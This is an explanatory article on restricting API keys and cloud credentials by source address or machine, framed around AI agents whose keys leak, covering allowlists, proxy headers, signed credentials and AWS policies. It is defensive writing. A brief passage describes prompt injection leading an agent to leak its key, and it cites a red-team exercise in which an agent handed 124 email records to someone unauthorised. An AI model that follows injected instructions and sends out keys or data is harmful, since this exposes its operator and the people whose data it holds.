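# Source-restricted credentials: limiting the damage when an AI agent's key leaks

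## What is a source-restricted credential, and what problem does it solve?

A source-restricted credential is a secret, such as an API key, that an online service accepts only from network addresses the credential's owner has approved. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs use.) If someone copies the key and tries it from an unapproved address, the service refuses the request. Some versions tie the credential to a particular machine instead of an address. AI agents are AI systems that act through tools, such as running code or calling other services. The restriction matters for them because they hold working keys while reading text that strangers may have written.

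### Credentials, and why an agent holds so many

A credential is what a program presents to a service to prove that it may act. Examples include passwords, API keys, access tokens and the private keys behind certificates. Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, broadly defines a secret in SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026) as any plain text that grants access when used.

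An agent needs several credentials because each service it uses issues its own. A coding agent might use one key to send prompts to a model provider, another to change code on a host such as GitHub, and a third to save files to cloud storage. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. They needed credentials for the model provider, code host, project tracking, messaging and monitoring. When the company audited the agents, it found 12 API keys, including a GitHub token, in one agent's shell start-up file.

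Keys like these are usually bearer credentials. The program puts the key in a header line of its request. The service looks up the key and, if it is active and has the right permissions, does what the request asks. The sender never has to show who it is. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key.

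A copied credential works as well as the original. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner has nothing missing to notice. Both copies keep working until the credential expires or somebody revokes it, which can take years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that, in a set of leaked credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

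### Addresses and allowlists

A request sent over the internet carries a return address, called an IP address, so that the reply can reach the sender. In IPv4, the older version of the system, this is a 32-bit number written as four smaller numbers separated by dots. RIPE NCC's *Understanding IP Addressing and CIDR Charts* puts the total number of IPv4 addresses at 4,294,967,296. The source address is the address from which a service sees a request arrive. It is harder to determine when other servers sit between the sender and the service, but the same basic idea applies.

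The source address is often not the sending machine's own. Many networks give their machines private addresses that work only inside the network, and a router at the edge replaces them with a public one on outgoing traffic. This is called network address translation, or NAT. *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) gives an example. A machine at the private address 10.0.0.10 opens a connection from port 3017 (a port is a number that distinguishes one connection from another). The router rewrites the packet to show 138.76.28.4, port 1024, as its source. It stores this mapping and reverses it for replies. Other machines on the network, at 10.0.0.1 and 10.0.0.2, share the same public address but use different port numbers.

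The egress address is the public address that traffic carries as it leaves a network. It identifies an exit, which any number of machines may share. Giotsas and Fayed note in *One IP address, many users* that one IPv4 address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users. Cloud services share their exits too. According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, requests from its Claude models to a customer's systems come from a block of addresses that several Anthropic services share, and no customer can have its own address.

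*Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)* (Fuller and Li, 2006) describes a compact notation for blocks of addresses, called the CIDR range. A range consists of an address and a length, as in 203.0.113.0/24. The length is the number of the address's 32 bits that are fixed. The rest can vary, so a range of length *k* contains 2^(32−*k*) addresses, and reducing *k* by one doubles the block. A /32 is one address, a /24 is 256 and a /16 is 65,536.

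An allowlist is the list of IP addresses and ranges from which a service will accept a credential. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* documents a typical one. A customer can enter up to 50 addresses or ranges, and once the list is active, OpenAI rejects API requests from anywhere else, even those with a valid key. The entries must be egress addresses, not the private address of the agent's machine, because OpenAI sees a request only after any address translation. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a similar check on every authenticated request, available to customers on its Enterprise plans.

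The control therefore adds one condition to the ordinary test:

**A request passes only if the credential is valid AND the source is approved.**

A plain bearer credential requires only the key, while a source-restricted credential also requires the request to come from an approved address. A stranger who shares the operator's outgoing IP address therefore still needs the key. An approved address doesn't expand what the key can do, because OpenAI applies the key's usual permissions to requests that pass the address check. The protection against a stolen key depends on how many addresses are approved. If the list contains a single /32, a stolen key works from only one address. OpenAI's limit would permit fifty /24 ranges, which would let the key work from 12,800 addresses.

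### How an agent's keys get out

Operators often run agents in a controlled environment, a set of machines and a network whose outgoing connections they limit. Keys still leak from these environments, sometimes through a connection the operator has to leave open. Maiti's development agents, for example, have access to GitHub because their work requires it, and an agent that can push code there can also push a key.

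Committed code is also the best-measured source of leaks, because anyone can scan public repositories. GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2025, up 34% on the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. According to GitGuardian's *AI Secrets Spread Fast*, keys for Hugging Face, a large platform that hosts open AI models, leaked more than 130,000 times, and leaks of keys for OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, grew by 4,661%. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% across public GitHub. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool for the gap, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

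GitGuardian sells secret scanning, so a large count is good for its business, and its total is not a count of usable keys. In public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, the company found 24,008 unique secrets and could confirm 2,117 as valid, just under 9%. The true share may be higher, because some kinds of secret are hard to check automatically. The AI figure counts keys for AI services, whoever held them, so it includes keys from ordinary websites that call a chatbot as well as keys from agents. It shows that such keys leak in large numbers, but not how often agents leak theirs.

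Before they leak, keys usually sit in configuration files and environment variables. An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. OpenAI shows developers how to load a key this way, which keeps it out of the source code but not out of reach of other software on the machine. Besides the shell file with 12 keys, Maiti reports a second agent whose main configuration file contained all of the agent's credentials and was readable by any process on the machine. According to *Credentials*, a product page from StepSecurity, another security vendor, malicious software packages search a short, public list of places where developer tools keep their keys and send what they find to the attacker. Anything that runs under the user's account can read a plaintext key, including an AI agent with access to the command line.

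GitGuardian studied data from one such campaign, Shai-Hulud 2, and counted 33,185 unique secrets across 6,943 compromised machines. About 59% of the machines were runners, the servers that build and test software automatically, rather than personal computers. An agent's environment is often more like a runner than a laptop, with many keys available and nobody watching the screen.

Keys also leak through logs and transcripts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key enters the text the model works from when a user pastes it into a prompt or a developer writes it into a tool's settings. From there it can pass into the conversation history, the execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, the code the agent writes and the error messages that code produces. These systems are designed to store information and make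 it easy to find again. Jones and Hardt warned of an earlier version of this problem in 2012, advising against putting tokens in web addresses because servers are very likely to log them. People also copy keys by hand. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's report began outside code repositories, in places such as Slack messages and support tickets.

A supplier that stores an operator's key can also leak it. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure does not establish that the intruders took every secret or used any of them. Customers still had to treat their keys as exposed, however well they had guarded their own machines.

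Manipulation is the route specific to agents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or message that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. An agent that can see its own key could then print it in a reply or send it to an outside address. There is less evidence for this last step than for the others. Maiti cites a two-week exercise in which Shapira and colleagues attacked agents in a live laboratory setting. In one case, an agent gave 124 email records to someone with no right to them. The agent leaked data rather than a key, but an agent that can read both could send a key just as easily.

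Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a vault for agents' keys, model the threat as a chain of five stages. Someone introduces a key, it spreads into various stores, something triggers its disclosure or misuse, it authorises harmful actions, and it stays usable outside the agent and organisation it came from. The chain is not based on a count of incidents. Source restriction acts on the last stage. The key may leak just as often as before and do just as much where it is accepted, but the copy no longer works everywhere.

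### One key, two attackers

Suppose an operator runs an agent on a machine with the private address 10.0.0.10. Everything on that network reaches the internet through one router, whose public address is 203.0.113.10. The agent holds a key for a code host, and the operator has told the code host to accept that key only from 203.0.113.10. (The address belongs to nobody. Arkko, Cotton and Vegoda (2010), in *IPv4 Address Blocks Reserved for Documentation*, list its block among three set aside for examples.)

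A thief finds the key in a configuration file that somebody published by mistake, and tries it from a laptop at home. The request reaches the code host from 198.51.100.7. The key is valid, but the code host refuses the request because that address is not on the list. OpenAI would reject the same attempt with an "unauthorized" response and the error code `ip_not_authorized`.

A source restriction does not stop an intruder who can run commands on the agent's machine, perhaps because the agent installed a malicious package. The intruder's request leaves through the same router as the agent's own traffic and arrives from 203.0.113.10, so its address is the same as that of a legitimate request. The code host accepts it because the key is valid and the source is approved. The intruder may not need to read the key if the agent's tools will attach it to a request.

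The thief's attempt is *outside use*, meaning use of a copied credential from a machine outside the approved addresses. The intruder's activity is *inside use*, meaning misuse of a credential from within those addresses. Inside use can also happen without a break-in. If a poisoned document leads the agent to delete a repository, the agent sends that request from its own machine with its own key. A compromised computer at 10.0.0.11 with a copy of the key would also pass the check, because the list contains the address of an exit, not of a particular machine.

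A single theft can involve both. Malware on the agent's machine can use the key on the spot, which is inside use, and also send a copy away for later. Without a source restriction, that copy keeps working after the operator wipes the machine, until somebody revokes the key. With one, the attacker can use the key only while able to send requests through the approved network. This helps, but OpenAI tells its customers that an allowlist will not prevent all unauthorised use of a key.

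The restriction also applies only to the service that enforces it. OpenAI's list covers API requests but not sign-in to its website, and an entry in the code host's list does not protect the agent's key to cloud storage. If an operator keeps 12 keys in a file and restricts one, a thief who copies the file can still use the other 11 from their own laptop.

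## How does a service check where a request comes from?

A service checks where a request comes from by finding the client's IP address and comparing it with the addresses approved for the key. The comparison takes only a few operations on binary numbers. Finding the right address is harder because many services receive requests through their own intermediate servers. The strength of the check also depends on where the service stores the list of approved addresses and how often it consults that list.

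### The check in order

Ory Talos is a server that issues API keys and verifies them on behalf of other services. Ory's *IP restrictions*, part of the documentation from the company that makes it, describes the check in detail:

1. A request to verify a key arrives, and Talos records the headers that carry address information.
2. Talos finds the key in its database, or in a cache (a temporary copy that saves a database lookup), and confirms that the key is active and has not expired.
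3. It determines the client's address, using the source that the administrator has configured.
4. It compares the address with the ranges on the key's allowlist. One match is enough.
5. It returns a success or the error code `VERIFICATION_ERROR_IP_NOT_ALLOWED`.

Each key has its own address list, so Talos has to find the key before it can compare addresses. Talos only reports whether the key is valid, and the service that asked must act on the result. Ory's *Derive tokens* warns that a reply can have the standard web success code, 200, while its `is_valid` field is false. A service that checked only the code would accept keys that Talos had refused.

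In step 4, the service compares bits. Suppose the operator from the earlier example has eight public addresses and lists them as 203.0.113.8/29. A matching address must have the same first 29 bits as 203.0.113.8. The first three numbers account for 24 of those bits, so the address must begin with 203.0.113, and the first five bits of its last number must match those of 8.

| Address | Last number in binary | Result |
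|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.8/29 (the rule) | 00001 000 | – |
| 203.0.113.10 | 00001 010 | Match |
| 203.0.113.20 | 00010 100 | No match |

The last three bits can take any value, so the range runs from 203.0.113.8 to 203.0.113.15. The thief's laptop at 198.51.100.7 is outside the range because its first number is different. IPv6, the newer address system, uses the same method with 128 bits, so a single IPv6 address is a /128. Some systems write an IPv4 address in IPv6 form, as in ::ffff:203.0.113.10. Talos converts it back before matching, so the format doesn't cause an allowed client to fail the check.

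If Talos cannot determine an address, it refuses the request, which engineers call failing closed. Firecrawl, whose service collects web pages for AI applications, also fails closed. According to its *IP Restrictions*, it rejects a request with a server error if it cannot verify the allowlist. Talos handles its limit on the number of requests differently. If the limiter breaks down, Talos lets traffic through, because blocking every customer would do more harm than a few excess requests.

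Talos and Firecrawl both treat an empty list of allowed addresses as no restriction, so an administrator who deletes the last entry lets the key be used from any address. Firecrawl says this keeps teams from locking themselves out before they have entered any addresses.

### Finding the address behind a proxy

When an agent connects directly to a service, the service can read the source address from the connection. That address is hard to fake because the service's replies go there. Talos uses this address by default.

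Many services put a reverse proxy or load balancer in front of their servers. Both pass requests on to the servers, and a load balancer also spreads them across several machines. The agent's connection ends at the proxy, which opens a new connection to the server. Every request therefore reaches the server from the proxy's address, whoever sent it. Petersson and Nilsson (2014), in *Forwarded HTTP Extension*, note that an address allowlist will not work in this arrangement unless the proxy is trustworthy and applies the list itself.

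A proxy can also write the client's address into a header, a practice that Petersson and Nilsson's standard formalises. The header used before the standard, `X-Forwarded-For`, is still common. Each proxy on the route adds the address it received the request from, so the header becomes a list with the earliest sender on the left. But a client can send the header already filled in. Petersson and Nilsson warn that nobody can rely on it to be correct, because every machine on the way, including the client, can change it.

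A Talos administrator can choose among four headers: `Cf-Connecting-Ip` behind the Cloudflare network, `True-Client-Ip` behind Akamai or Cloudflare's enterprise service, `X-Real-Ip` behind the NGINX web server, and `X-Forwarded-For` behind a standard reverse proxy. The choice applies to every key. The setting doesn't specify which proxies may write the header, so the administrator has to make sure requests can reach Talos only through the intended proxy.

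With `X-Forwarded-For`, Talos reads the leftmost entry. This is the original client's address if every entry is accurate, but the client controls it. http.dev's *X-Forwarded-For*, a reference page for web developers, says the header alone is never enough for an access decision and advises the outermost proxy to overwrite it when the sender is untrusted. Talos can rely on the leftmost entry only if the proxy does this. If the proxy just adds to what the client sent, the client can choose the address that Talos checks, and the allowlist no longer limits the use of a stolen key.

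Reading the list from the right avoids this dependence. Frachtwerk's *API Token IP Whitelist*, the documentation for another product that restricts API tokens by address, gives the example chain 203.0.113.42, 172.18.0.3, fd11:eda7:473a::e. The server starts at the right, skips the last two addresses because they belong to proxies it trusts, and takes the next one, 203.0.113.42, as the client's. Anything the client wrote would be further left, and the server ignores it. This method requires the operator to keep the list of trusted proxies accurate whenever the proxies change.

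A server can also ignore the header unless the connection comes from a trusted proxy. Ricoh's *Configure environment behind proxy* describes such a server. If the administrator forgets to name the proxy, the server treats the proxy's address as the client's, and the API key check fails to match the real client. Legitimate users then lose access, which makes the mistake easy to notice.

A missing header can cause a failure that is harder to notice. If the chosen header is empty, Talos uses the address of the connection instead, which is the proxy's address when Talos is behind a proxy. The example key in the how-to version of Ory's *IP restrictions* accepts 10.0.0.0/8, a large block of private addresses. If the proxy has an address in that block and stops sending the header, every caller appears to come from an approved address. Ory's claim that misconfigured proxies cannot bypass the restriction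 is too strong, because Talos refuses a request when it has no address but cannot detect a wrong address.

The same problem arises when a service receives the agent's request and calls Talos to verify the key. The connection to Talos comes from the service, so the service has to pass on the agent's address in the header that Talos reads.

### A list in the service's records

Once the service has the right address, it checks that address against a list of allowed ones. Most of the products described so far keep the list in their own records rather than in the key, so the owner can change the list without replacing the key. If an intruder takes over one network, for example, the owner can remove that network's address while agents elsewhere keep using the same key.

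Changes to the list take a little time to reach every server. Firecrawl applies them within about a minute, and OpenAI tells customers to wait up to 15 minutes. Talos keeps checking every request against the old list until its cached copy expires, then uses the new one.

The owner also has to know which list applies. Firecrawl has one list for all of a team's keys, while Talos has a separate list for each key. OpenAI has lists for whole organisations and for individual projects, and a project's active list replaces the organisation's. At Turnkey, which provides infrastructure for cryptocurrency wallets, a key's own list likewise overrides the organisation's list. Removing an address from the organisation's list may therefore leave it approved for a project or key that has its own list. Cloudflare's *Restrict tokens* describes how an owner can approve a range and exclude particular addresses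 or smaller ranges from it within a single list.

A refusal can reveal something about the list of approved addresses. Talos does not disclose the approved ranges when it rejects a request. Firecrawl tells callers their own address and that it is not on the list, which helps a legitimate user find a configuration mistake but tells a thief little new.

### A list inside the credential

The issuer can instead write the approved addresses into the credential and sign it, so the service doesn't need to store the list. The service checks the signature to confirm that nobody has changed the credential, then checks whether the client's address is one of those listed.

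Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, can check where a file storage request comes from by using a shared access signature (SAS), a set of fields that the client adds to a web address. Some fields give the permissions and the period of validity. According to Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*, an optional field named `sip` gives the IPv4 address, or range of addresses, that requests may come from. The value `168.1.5.60-168.1.5.70` covers 11 addresses, because the range includes both ends. Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* explains that the fields contain all the information Azure needs to grant access.

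The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly compute the right code for a different message. Microsoft's *Service SAS examples* shows the process for an early version without an address field. The issuer joins the permissions, dates, storage path and other values into one string, with a line break after each value, and computes the HMAC of that string. Versions that support `sip` also include the address in the string. When a request arrives, Azure rebuilds the string from the fields and recomputes the code. If somebody has changed the address or deleted the field, the codes differ and Azure refuses the request.

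The signature protects the list from changes, but the list may already be wrong when the issuer signs it. In *Azure Blob Storage integration with Adobe Experience Manager throws 403*, Shanigarapu (2025) answers a customer whose restricted SAS failed with Adobe's publishing software. Azure refused some of the requests because they came from its internal addresses, not from the address in the `sip` field. The customer needed a new SAS, whereas an OpenAI customer could have edited the list.

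SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote machines, has a similar restriction. In an SSH certificate, a certification authority signs a user's public key together with conditions on its use. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft standard by a developer of the widely used OpenSSH software, defines a `source-address` option. This option lists CIDR ranges or patterns such as `192.0.2.*`, and a server must refuse connections from anywhere else. The authority's signature covers the rest of the certificate, so the holder cannot alter the list.

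The address list in an SSH certificate is a "critical option", and a server must reject any certificate that has a critical option it does not recognise. This rule keeps a certificate with an unknown restriction from granting access by accident, according to the FreeBSD operating system's copy of OpenSSH's format description.

Macaroons allow a holder to add restrictions but not to remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them at Google and two universities as a replacement for plain bearer tokens. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The service keeps a secret root key *K* and builds the signature in a chain:

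- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first caveat)
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second caveat)

The finished macaroon contains only the last signature. To add a caveat, a holder signs it using that signature as the key, then replaces the old signature with the result. Removing the second caveat would require *s*₁, which the holder of the finished macaroon does not have and cannot work out from *s*₂. The service has *K*, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the last signature with the one it received. Every caveat must be true for the request to pass, so adding one can never widen access.

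In one of the paper's examples, a storage service gives an online forum a macaroon for data blocks 100 to 500. The forum adds caveats that limit the macaroon to block 235, to an earlier expiry time and to requests from 192.0.32.7, then gives the result to a user. The forum can add these caveats without contacting the storage service. López-Alt (2013) studied the scheme formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues report that her work includes complete proofs for three versions of it.

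All of these designs depend on keeping the signing key secret, since anyone who has it can issue a credential with any list. None of them hides the list, and the addresses in a SAS or an ordinary macaroon caveat are readable text. A thief can therefore see where the credential would work, but this matters little if the thief cannot send requests from those addresses.

The main drawback of signing the list is that the owner can't change it afterward. A new credential can have a new list, but the old credential keeps its original list for as long as the service accepts that credential.

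### Checking every request

A service that checks an agent's address only at sign-in protects the password or key but not the session token it then issues. If the token works for eight hours, somebody who copies it an hour after sign-in can use it from anywhere for the remaining seven.

Each of the web services above closes this gap by checking every request. Firecrawl checks requests to start a job, read its status or cancel it, as well as the long-lived connections that report its progress.

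If a server cached only the fact that a key is valid, it would accept the key from an unapproved address until the cache entry expired. Talos also caches the approved address ranges and checks the client's address against them on every request, so a request from an unapproved address such as 198.51.100.7 fails even if the agent used the same key successfully a second earlier.

SSH can check a client's address less often than a web service can because a login and the session that follows use the same connection. The address stays fixed while that connection is open, and someone who copies the certificate has to open a new connection, which triggers a new check. Web requests can arrive over many separate connections, so checking one does not cover the others.

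### Credentials made from other credentials

Agents often use derived credentials, which are tokens obtained with an existing credential. Ory's *Credential types* describes an orchestrator (a program that coordinates several agents) that holds a long-lived API key and derives a short-lived token from it for each agent or tool call. If an agent leaks its token, the thief can use only that token's permissions, and only until it expires.

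Talos can issue the token as a macaroon or as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a widely used format for signed data. It first checks the request's address against the parent key's allowlist, then copies the list into the new token's `acl` field and signs the token. The requester cannot substitute a different list. When an agent later presents the token, Talos compares the agent's address with the copy and does not look at the parent key again.

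The parent's list therefore has to include the addresses of both the orchestrator and the agents. If these are 203.0.113.10 and 203.0.113.20, a leaked JWT would work from either. The holder of a macaroon, however, can add a caveat that narrows the list to the agents' address.

The token has its own copy of the parent key's address restrictions, so later changes to the parent do not affect it. Suppose an operator has an unrestricted key and derives a one-hour token from it at 9:00, then discovers a leak at 9:10 and restricts the key to 203.0.113.10. Once the cache updates, the key fails from other addresses, but the token still works from anywhere until 10:00. Revoking the key would not stop the token either. Ory's *Security model* explains that revocation immediately prevents new derivations but leaves existing tokens valid until they expire.

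The copied list can also block legitimate agents. If the operator moves an agent to a new network and updates the parent's list, the agent's existing token still has the old list, so Talos refuses it and the agent needs a new token.

Ory accepts these delays because checking a token without a database lookup is fast and keeps working when the database is down. To limit the delay, Ory recommends lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for tokens that one service uses to call another, and 1 to 5 minutes for sensitive operations. An operator who cannot wait can withdraw the signing key, but this invalidates every token signed with it, including those of unaffected agents.

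Other systems link the two credentials more closely. HashiCorp's *Parent Child Token Hierarchy* demonstrates this with Vault, a server that stores secrets. In its example, a parent token lasts 5 minutes and its child lasts 15. When the parent expires, Vault revokes the child too, although the child had several minutes left.

Services can also verify a Talos JWT themselves, using Ory's published keys, without contacting Talos. Standard JWT software then checks the signature, and the issuer and expiry time if configured to, but the developer has to add the check that the client's address is on the token's `acl` list. If the developer leaves it out, the service accepts a restricted token from any address. A JWT verifier that does not support `acl` can ignore it, whereas an SSH server must reject a certificate whose address restriction it does not support. A service behind a gateway also has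 to find the client's real address again, because the connection it receives comes from the gateway.

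## How can a credential be tied to the one machine it was issued to?

A cloud provider can tie a credential to one machine by recording where it issued the credential and comparing that with where each request comes from. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has supported this since March 2023 for the credentials it gives to the virtual machines that customers rent. The check can distinguish between two machines that share a public address, and operators don't have to list any addresses. It covers only requests to AWS, so an agent's key for an outside code host still needs an ordinary allowlist.

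### The fixed list and its upkeep

AWS accepts or refuses a request by applying policies, which are rules the customer writes. A policy can contain conditions that test facts about the request. AWS calls each of these facts a condition key, which is a label, not a secret. The condition key `aws:SourceIp` contains the public address the request came from. An operator can write a policy that denies every request from outside 203.0.113.0/24, which works much like OpenAI's allowlist.

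According to *Restricting IAM User Access by Source IP*, a guide on AWS's community site re:Post, restricting keys by source IP address suits long-lived keys that older software uses from data centres with fixed addresses. The recommended policy blocks all long-lived keys by default. If an administrator marks a user as an exception, that user's keys work, but only from the listed IP ranges.

A fixed list allows every machine behind the same network exit, and it needs editing whenever the network changes. AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* describes this maintenance problem in policies that list private networks. Customers have to update the policies each time they add or delete a network, which makes mistakes more likely, and long lists are hard to audit even when software maintains them.

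### Netflix's early attempt

On AWS, an operator can give a virtual machine (an EC2 instance) a role, which is a named set of permissions. AWS then supplies temporary credentials for that role, and the machine collects them from the metadata service, a small web service that only that machine can reach. packetmischief.ca's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration* warns that any software on the machine may be able to read the credentials, so an intruder could copy them to another computer.

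Netflix had to deal with this on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *How Netflix Secures AWS Cloud Credentials* reports that the company ran hundreds of thousands of virtual servers on AWS. In 2018 Bengtson, in *Detecting Credential Compromise in AWS*, described how its security team could find stolen credentials without an up-to-date list of every server's address. Compiling such a list in a large environment could delay detection by more than 30 minutes. His method uses CloudTrail, the AWS log of requests, and learns each address from the machine's own behaviour:

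1. When AWS issues a credential to a machine, the detector adds a row to a table with the machine's identifier and leaves the address blank.
2. When the credential's first request appears in the log, the detector enters its source address in the row.
3. The detector compares every later request with that address and raises an alert if they differ.
4. If AWS issues the machine no new credentials for six hours, the detector deletes the row. AWS normally replaces them every one to six hours.

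If a thief used the credential before the machine did, the detector would record the thief's address in its table. It would still raise an alert when the machine made its first request, but it would flag that request instead of the thief's. Bengtson suggests having each machine make a harmless request as it starts, so that its address is recorded first. He also lists causes of false alarms, such as an operator attaching a new address to the machine.

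This method detects a theft only after AWS has logged a request, which AWS may already have carried out. AWS now sells a comparable detector, GuardDuty. According to packetmischief.ca, GuardDuty alerts when someone uses a machine's credential outside AWS or from a machine in another customer account. Neither alert covers use from a second machine in the same account.

Netflix also blocked outside use directly. *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, a 2018 conference talk by Bengtson and McPeak, describes a policy that denies every request unless it comes from a public address, private network or private connection to AWS on Netflix's list. Netflix could apply the policy only to applications on its internal networks, because its public-facing systems used too many addresses for the team to track.

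An outside researcher tested the policy while looking for flaws in return for a reward. He exploited a vulnerable application to get its credentials, but when he tried them from his own computer, AWS refused his requests, including those the role had permission to make. Netflix offered him more money to get around the restriction, and the attempts that followed set off many alerts. Bengtson took this as proof that the control works. It is good evidence that it blocks outside use, but it is a single case reported by the people who built the control.

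Netflix also gave its developers restricted credentials. An internal tool called ConsoleMe issued credentials that lasted up to an hour and carried a condition limiting them to the company's virtual private network (VPN). If a developer accidentally published one, it would not work outside Netflix. The same arrangement would suit a coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop with the developer's credentials.

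Both restrictions still approved Netflix's environment as a whole. A credential copied from one internal server to another would pass the check.

### Two records of one location

AWS's method relies on virtual private clouds (VPCs) and VPC endpoints. A VPC is a private network that a customer creates inside AWS, with its own range of private addresses. A VPC endpoint lets machines in that network reach an AWS service without using the public internet. Each VPC has a unique identifier, but different VPCs can use the same private addresses.

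Before 2023, a customer who wanted to confine a machine's credential had to write the VPC identifiers or addresses into a policy. AWS announced in *IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties* (2023) that each credential issued to a virtual machine would carry that machine's VPC and private address. A policy can compare these with the VPC and address the request came from.

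| Condition key | What it contains | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| `aws:Ec2InstanceSourceVpc` | The VPC of the machine that received the credential | The credential |
| `aws:Ec2InstanceSourcePrivateIPv4` | That machine's main private address | The credential |
| `aws:SourceVpc` | The VPC to which the endpoint belongs | The request |
| `aws:VpcSourceIp` | The address from which the endpoint received the request | The request |

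AWS needs both kinds of record because they become available at different times. community.aws' *Can We Use aws:SourceVpc Condition Without a VPC Endpoint?* explains that when a credential is issued, there is no way to tell where somebody will later copy it. The endpoint can detect where a request comes from but has no part in issuing the credential. Comparing the records requires no secret beyond the credential itself, whereas using a token bound to a private key also requires that key.

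AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* (2023) gives a policy with two deny statements. One denies the request if the two VPCs differ, and the other denies it if the two addresses differ:

**Deny if the VPCs differ OR the private addresses differ.**

The policy denies any request unless both the VPCs and the addresses match. It grants no permissions of its own, so the machine's role must also allow the action.

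Both statements compare two facts about the request, so the policy doesn't name a specific VPC or address. An operator who starts a hundred machines in a new network doesn't have to change the policy, because AWS records the right values in each machine's credentials.

### One credential, six requests

Suppose AWS issues a credential to an agent's machine at the private address 10.0.1.15 in network A. The operator has applied the policy, and networks A and B each have an endpoint for the service the agent uses. The table shows what happens to requests made with that credential from different places.

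| Where the request comes from | VPC seen | Address seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine, through A's endpoint | A | 10.0.1.15 | Passes |
| Another machine in A, through A's endpoint | A | 10.0.1.16 | Denied, wrong address |
| A machine in B that also has 10.0.1.15, through B's endpoint | B | 10.0.1.15 | Denied, wrong VPC |
| A laptop on the internet | None | None | Denied, no match |
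| The agent's machine, over the public route | None | None | Denied, no match |
| Malicious code on the agent's machine, through A's endpoint | A | 10.0.1.15 | Passes |

The other machine in network A would pass Netflix's check and any allowlist that included the network's public address. AWS refuses the machine's request because it reaches the endpoint with its private address, before any router has replaced that address with a shared one.

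A policy that checked only the private address would accept the copied credential from the machine in network B, because anybody can create a private network and give a machine the address 10.0.1.15. AWS tells customers always to check the VPC as well. Checking only the VPC is safer than checking only the address, since the VPC's identifier is unique, and AWS considers this a reasonable choice. But the credential would then work on every machine that can use A's endpoint.

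AWS refuses the laptop's request because it does not pass through a VPC endpoint. The request therefore has no VPC or private address to compare, and the policy treats a missing value as a mismatch.

Requests from the agent's own machine also fail if they take the public route, for the same reason. This is the policy's main drawback. The operator needs an endpoint for every AWS service the agent uses, or has to exempt the services that lack one. Applying the policy before creating the endpoints will block the agent's legitimate work.

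The malicious code passes the check because it uses the right credential from the right machine. Matching the location more precisely does not prevent this kind of inside use. In a post quoted by Curated SQL, Bengtson described the same limit in Netflix's controls, which do not prevent compromise when an attacker can run code on the server. The policy also cannot distinguish between agents that share a virtual machine, and any of them that can reach the metadata service can obtain the machine's credential.

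### When the endpoint is in another network

Despite its name, `aws:SourceVpc` does not always identify the network that contains the sending machine. The community.aws article describes a test with two networks joined by a private link, which AWS calls peering. The machine was in one network and the endpoint in the other. AWS refused the request when the policy approved the machine's network, but allowed it when the policy approved the endpoint's network.

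Some operators save money or effort by putting their endpoints in one shared central network. The credential would record the agent's network, but the request would show the central one, so AWS's policy would deny the agent even on its own machine. These operators need either an endpoint in each agent's network or a less precise rule.

Peering is also a reason to check the private address. If network C is peered with network A, a machine in C can send requests through A's endpoint. Those requests show A as their VPC, so only the private address shows that they come from a different machine.

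### What the policy has to let through

AWS services often call one another on a customer's behalf. An agent might ask Athena, AWS's data query service, to search files in S3, AWS's file storage service. Athena then requests the files using the agent's role. Because this request comes from Athena, its network details do not match those of the agent's machine. AWS's policy therefore applies only when the condition key `aws:ViaAWSService` is false, meaning the caller made the request directly.

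This exception alone doesn't help a thief with a copied credential, because the first request to Athena would still have to come from the agent's machine. But if the operator had also exempted Athena, perhaps because it had no endpoint, a thief could send it a query from anywhere, and Athena's own request for the files would be allowed. Before exempting a service, an operator should therefore consider which other services it can call.

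Encrypted disks need an exception because AWS has to contact its key management service to unlock a disk when attaching it to a machine. The request comes from an infrastructure role that AWS uses to identify the machine. AWS's first published examples omitted this exception, and the company corrected them on 5 April 2023, about a month after launch. packetmischief.ca advises operators to exempt only the infrastructure role, because exempting the agent's role as well would remove the restriction from the credential the agent uses.

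For a service without an endpoint, AWS suggests listing the service's actions as exceptions. Its example exempts Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that manages users and permissions. Someone with a copied credential could then make any IAM request the role permits, from any location. This exception matters only if the agent's role has IAM permissions, and it is dangerous if the role can create users or new keys. An operator can also exempt an entire role by tagging it, but the policy then no longer protects that role's credentials.

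The policy applies only to credentials that AWS issued to a virtual machine, not to those of Lambda, its service for running short programs without a dedicated machine. The two recorded values are available only when the caller signs a request with the machine's own role credential, so a derived credential for another role needs its own restriction.

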